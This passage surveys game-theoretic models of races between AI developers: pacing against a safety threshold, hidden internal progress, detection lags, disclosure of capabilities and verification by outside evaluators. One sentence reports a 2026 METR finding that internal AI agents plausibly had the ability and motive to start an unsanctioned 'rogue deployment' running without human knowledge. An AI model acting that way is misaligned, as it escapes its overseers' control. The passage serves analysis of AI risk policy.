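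The general case is unsettled for detection rates between $\bar\omega$ and $\omega^{\rm cap}$. The argument for the constant-hazard race works because a firm gains by stopping first at every date, however late. In other races, it may gain only by stopping early. Suppose profits are exponential as before, but the erosion rate $\beta$ falls slowly from 0.25 to zero as the technology advances. The detection rate above which a firm gains by stopping first then rises from about 1/15 early in the race to 1/10 late in it. At a rate of 0.08, a firm near the start would gain by stopping first, so the firms cannot both plan from the outset to race forever. But if they got far enough, each would again do best to keep going as long as it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh's theorems do not rule out an equilibrium in which the firms sometimes stop early and otherwise never stop.

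## Races with restarts, hidden capabilities or public progress

So far, a firm that stopped could never resume, and firms could learn only that a rival had stopped. Real developers can slow down and speed up again, and they learn about each other mainly from the systems they release. Models that allow for this find mixed effects of information. In one, racing forever can be an equilibrium even when nothing is hidden. In others, firms take more risks because they know more about each other.

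### A race with a brake

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from zero to one at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between zero and one. The hazard is zero while the frontier is at or below this threshold. It is positive once the frontier passes the threshold, and it never falls as the distance between them grows. A system beyond the threshold stays dangerous even while its developer pauses, whereas in the earlier race only development created risk. Profits are again exponential, with own-technology gain $\alpha$ and erosion rate $\beta$.

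Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always develops at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed $g$. If they are a little above the threshold, both pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race forever because waiting would not be worthwhile. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the firm ahead plays its best reply, which may be to slow down at once, to extend its lead before slowing down, or never to slow down.

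For a worked case, keep $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, raise the discount rate to 0.3 (the model needs $r>\alpha-\beta$), and let the threshold advance at half speed, with a constant hazard of 0.2 above it. For two level firms on the threshold, in units of current profit, pacing and racing forever are worth

$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}=5.71,\qquad R=\frac{1}{r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta}=4 .$$

Both firms therefore prefer to pace. But if they are already more than 0.62 above the threshold, which would mean a pause of more than 1.24 units of time, they do better to keep racing.

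Whether the firms pace depends on the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh first look at Markov perfect equilibria, which are subgame-perfect equilibria where a firm's speed depends only on the current technology levels and the safety threshold.

| Constant hazard above the threshold | In the worked case | Which strategies form an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.125 | Racing |
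| Between the two cutoffs | 0.125 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 0.25 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, even a binding agreement to pace would leave both worse off. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up when it slows to the speed of the threshold while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader gains by slowing for a while, whatever its rival does. For a hazard that rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the same cutoffs but compare them with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

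Between the cutoffs, a firm cannot bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm on the threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races. Slowing until the rival catches up and then racing again is worth 0.3396 per unit of the firm's profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

Each firm sees the other perfectly in this model, so racing forever does not always require a detection lag. When the threshold barely moves, the cutoffs approach $\alpha-\beta$ and $\alpha$. If stops are permanent and the hazard is constant and below $\alpha$, neither firm ever stops, because its rival would carry on alone. Restarts help because a firm that holds back can resume as soon as its rival breaks away, so firms can hold back at hazards between $\alpha-\beta$ and $\alpha$. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this also holds for strategies that depend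 on the whole history. If the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, the firms can pace forever from the threshold exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Each firm paces until one of them departs from pacing, and then both race forever.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, the racing equilibrium still exists at some hazard levels even when the threshold advances almost as fast as the firms can. When $r+\lambda<\alpha$ and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, in one equilibrium the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. An outsider who bore part of the damage from a disaster would prefer pacing.

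### Cheating that stays hidden

Firms usually have more capable systems in-house than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that each system stays internal for a fixed lag $L$ before its release. Only released systems earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival. A firm that exceeds the speed $g$ can therefore race unseen for a period $L$. Its rival keeps to $g$ until the firm releases a system more advanced than that speed allows, and then races too. Since the rival cannot go faster than full speed, it never catches up, and the cheating firm keeps a lead of $(1-g)L$.

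Counted from the date on which the first hidden progress reaches the market, cheating is worth

$$B(L)=\int_0^L p(s)\,e^{(\alpha-\beta g-r)s}\,ds+\int_L^\infty p(s)\,e^{(\alpha-\beta-r)s+\beta(1-g)L}\,ds,$$

where $p(s)=\exp\big(-\int_0^s\lambda((1-g)u)\,du\big)$ is the probability that a firm racing away from the threshold has escaped disaster for a time $s$. The first integral covers the time when the rival's products still come from its paced development. In the second, both firms sell what they developed at full speed, and the term $\beta(1-g)L$ is the lasting benefit of the lead.

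Fudenberg and Koh then ask when joint pacing is a Nash equilibrium. If the effective hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, pacing is never an equilibrium. If the effective hazard is at or above that cutoff and the hazard itself stays below $(1-g)\alpha$ at every distance, pacing is an equilibrium if and only if $L\le L^*$, where $B(L^*)=P$. If the effective hazard is at least $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag. In the remaining case, the hazard eventually rises to at least $(1-g)\alpha$ but the effective hazard stays below it. Pacing still requires $B(L)\le P$ there, but the theorem does not establish that this condition is sufficient.

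They give no numerical value for $L^*$. In the worked case, the formula reduces to $B(L)=8-4e^{-L/8}$.

| Lag before release | Permanent lead from cheating | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.71 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.88 | 5.71 |
| 4.48 | 2.24 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 6.53 | 5.71 |

The longest lag at which the firms can keep the pace is about 4.48 units of time. This limit depends heavily on the hazard, and is 1.2 at a hazard of 0.15 and 12.2 at a hazard of 0.24.

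A longer detection lag makes cheating more attractive only because the rival holds back for longer. The cheating firm races in any case, so its own technology and the hazard it faces are the same at every lag. Each extra instant of delay raises the firm's profits after detection by a proportion $\beta(1-g)$, and this gain is permanent because punishment does not remove the firm's lead. At a lag of 4.48, those profits are 75% higher than they would be if the rival had raced from the start.

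In the race with permanent stops, by contrast, the lag hurts a firm that stops, because its rival continues without knowing. The lag therefore adds a bad equilibrium, but the equilibria in which both firms stop survive, because past $\tau^R$ a firm wants to stop if its rival has, whether or not the rival can observe it. Pacing is equally robust only when the hazard is at least $(1-g)\alpha$. At lower hazards the firms hold back for fear of punishment, so a long lag destroys this good equilibrium. Racing is the bad Nash equilibrium, and it exists at every lag, because a firm that drops behind a racing rival does not lower the hazard.

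The extension assumes that internal systems are harmless until their release, but evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. If internal systems are dangerous, a cheating firm bears the hazard throughout the lag, before its hidden progress earns anything. If the safety threshold applies to internal systems too and the other numbers stay the same, racing from the start at a lag of 4.48 is worth about 3.2, against 5.71 for pacing. Pacing would then be easier to sustain than Fudenberg and Koh's cutoff implies, but if one firm did cheat, the other would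 face a danger it could not see.

### Knowing how close the rival is

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. This seems to conflict with the older *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article), which found that the danger tends to grow as developers learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

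In the two-firm version of their model, each firm has a capability drawn at random between zero and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between zero and one. The firm with the higher capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster. A firm gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, $1-e$ if its rival does, and 0 after a disaster. The parameter $e$ measures enmity, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

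Suppose both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The laggard lets the leader win only if $es\le\Delta$. To avoid being overtaken, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below $\Delta/e$, which is close to zero when the two firms are nearly equal.

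If each firm knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses safety $x/(1+e)$, or full safety if that is more than one. Only weak firms take large risks, and a weak firm wins only if its rival is weak too. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose $\mu/(2e)$, again up to full safety. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Neither capability known | Own capability known | Both known |
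|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Firms that know neither capability are safest in every row. In the third row, firms that know both capabilities are safer than firms that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, which occurs when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

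Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the result also depends on luck. In their model, two states choose safety in the same way, but the better performer does not always win. With performance $k_i$ equal to capability minus safety, state $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}} .$$

The decisiveness $m$ measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. At $m=0$ each developer is equally likely to win, and as $m$ grows the better performer's chance of winning approaches 1. The perfect Bayesian equilibria are solved for three cases, in which capabilities are unknown, private or public.

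The case of two states that know they are equally capable shows why decisiveness matters. A small cut in safety improves a state's chance of beating its rival but endangers a victory it already has an even chance of winning. These effects balance at a safety level of $2/(m\eta)$, where $\eta$ is enmity. With $\eta=0.9$, both states are fully safe up to $m=2.2$, but safety falls to 0.56 at $m=4$ and 0.22 at $m=10$.

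When capabilities are public, states compete harder if they find out they are close and less if they find out they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that unknown capabilities are always at least as safe as private ones. Public capabilities can be safer or more dangerous than private ones, depending on $m$. In their example, with $\mu=1.44$ and $\eta=0.9$, public capabilities are safer below $m=6$ and more dangerous above it. When luck plays no part, the risks with public and private capabilities are almost identical for these values, at about 49.5%, so the difference in risk above $m=6$ may be small.

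Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. After Sputnik, the Soviet lead in space was public and small, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. In the missile race of the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind. The United States built faster instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The fourth case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states with no prospect of catching up have chosen not to race. These cases do not test the model, because each was chosen to fit one cell of a table.

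### Knowing that the rival has stopped

The findings on capabilities are compatible with the case for faster detection of a stop, because they concern different information. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, the race always goes ahead, and each side chooses its safety once, without being able to respond to the other's choice. Firms that learn about capabilities learn how much they could gain by cutting corners, which is a great deal when rivals are close. In the race with permanent stops, two active firms already know they are level, so they have nothing to learn about capabilities. A firm instead learns from the signal that its rival will advance no further, which removes its own reason to go on once it is past $\tau^R$.

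The atomic bomb shows how learning about a rival's progress differs from learning that the rival has dropped out. A precise estimate of German progress in 1940 might have sped up the American effort if it had shown a close race, but reliable news that Germany was out of the race would have weakened the case for making the effort at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

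Detecting a rival's stop also has limited value. Before $\tau^R$, a firm that learns its rival has stopped carries on, knowing only that it is now racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that faster detection can at first do harm when a firm suspects its rival would never stop, whatever it saw, because waiting for confirmation of a stop becomes more attractive than stopping first.

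Pacing is harder to fit into this distinction because it means keeping to a capability level. Firms that published detailed results to prove their restraint would also show each other how close the race was. An evaluator could avoid this by reporting only whether each firm was within the agreed limit.

Firms may also learn about the technology itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races. In the model, certainty about what it takes to succeed encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases. Research results that show firms how to succeed could therefore offset some of the benefit of good monitoring.

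### What a firm could see in 2026

A rival's releases are a poor guide to whether it has halted, even though they are the easiest thing to watch. A firm that stops development today can keep releasing systems it has already built, so its rival may see no change until the backlog runs out. The gap between internal and released systems then sets a minimum detection lag. A minimum lag is especially damaging because it rules out the quick detections that can make stopping first worthwhile even when the average lag is long.

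Inspection from inside could do better, and a first trial has taken place. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the period ended. The pilot covered misalignment rather than whether a company was still developing, but it gives an idea of how long such work takes. If a similar review came out every quarter and reported halts, a halt would become public after nine to 22 weeks.

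Whether that is fast enough depends on how soon disaster is likely to come. In the constant-hazard race, disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. If the unit is a year, a lag of 9 to 22 weeks makes stopping first worth about 7.0 times current profit, compared with 1.18 for racing forever. If the unit is a month, the same lag makes stopping first worth only about 0.9 times current profit, and both firms racing forever is an equilibrium again.

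An evaluator who worked inside a laboratory all year and could notify rivals directly would remove most of this delay. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as a possible "embedded evaluator" that could track internal research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead asks that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. These reviews would make capabilities harder to hide, but a rival would still have to wait for the next one to learn of a halt.

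Access of this kind is also better suited to verifying a limit on the pace of development than a halt. An evaluator can catch a firm exceeding the limit by finding one system that is too advanced, but confirming a halt requires establishing that no development is going on anywhere, including at undisclosed sites. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest, but acknowledge that a lack of ways to verify an agreement could still prevent one.

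Outside evidence of a halt can also be ambiguous. A fall in a data centre's power use, a cancelled chip order or a long gap between releases might reveal a halt within days, but each could have another cause, such as repairs, a change of supplier or a failed training run. These signals would shorten the detection lag but cause false alarms, which Fudenberg and Koh's model excludes.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only an actual stop can produce a signal. If monitors also produce false alarms, even rarely, never stopping becomes an equilibrium at every detection rate. Suppose both firms plan never to stop. Every report a firm receives in this equilibrium is false, so by Bayes' rule the firm should ignore it. It would therefore also ignore a true report if its rival did stop. A firm that stops first can expect no response, and racing is always better than stopping alone.

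This argument depends on a firm being certain that its rival would never stop, and a little doubt weakens it. Suppose a firm in the constant-hazard race receives a report and must either stop at once or race forever, while its rival ignores all reports. The firm does better to race only if it thinks the report is at least 19 times as likely to be false as true. If firms do act on reports, a false report can make one of them stop while its rival is still racing, which leaves it much worse off. But monitors can then send the rival a true report of that stop, which may end a race that neither firm meant to end.
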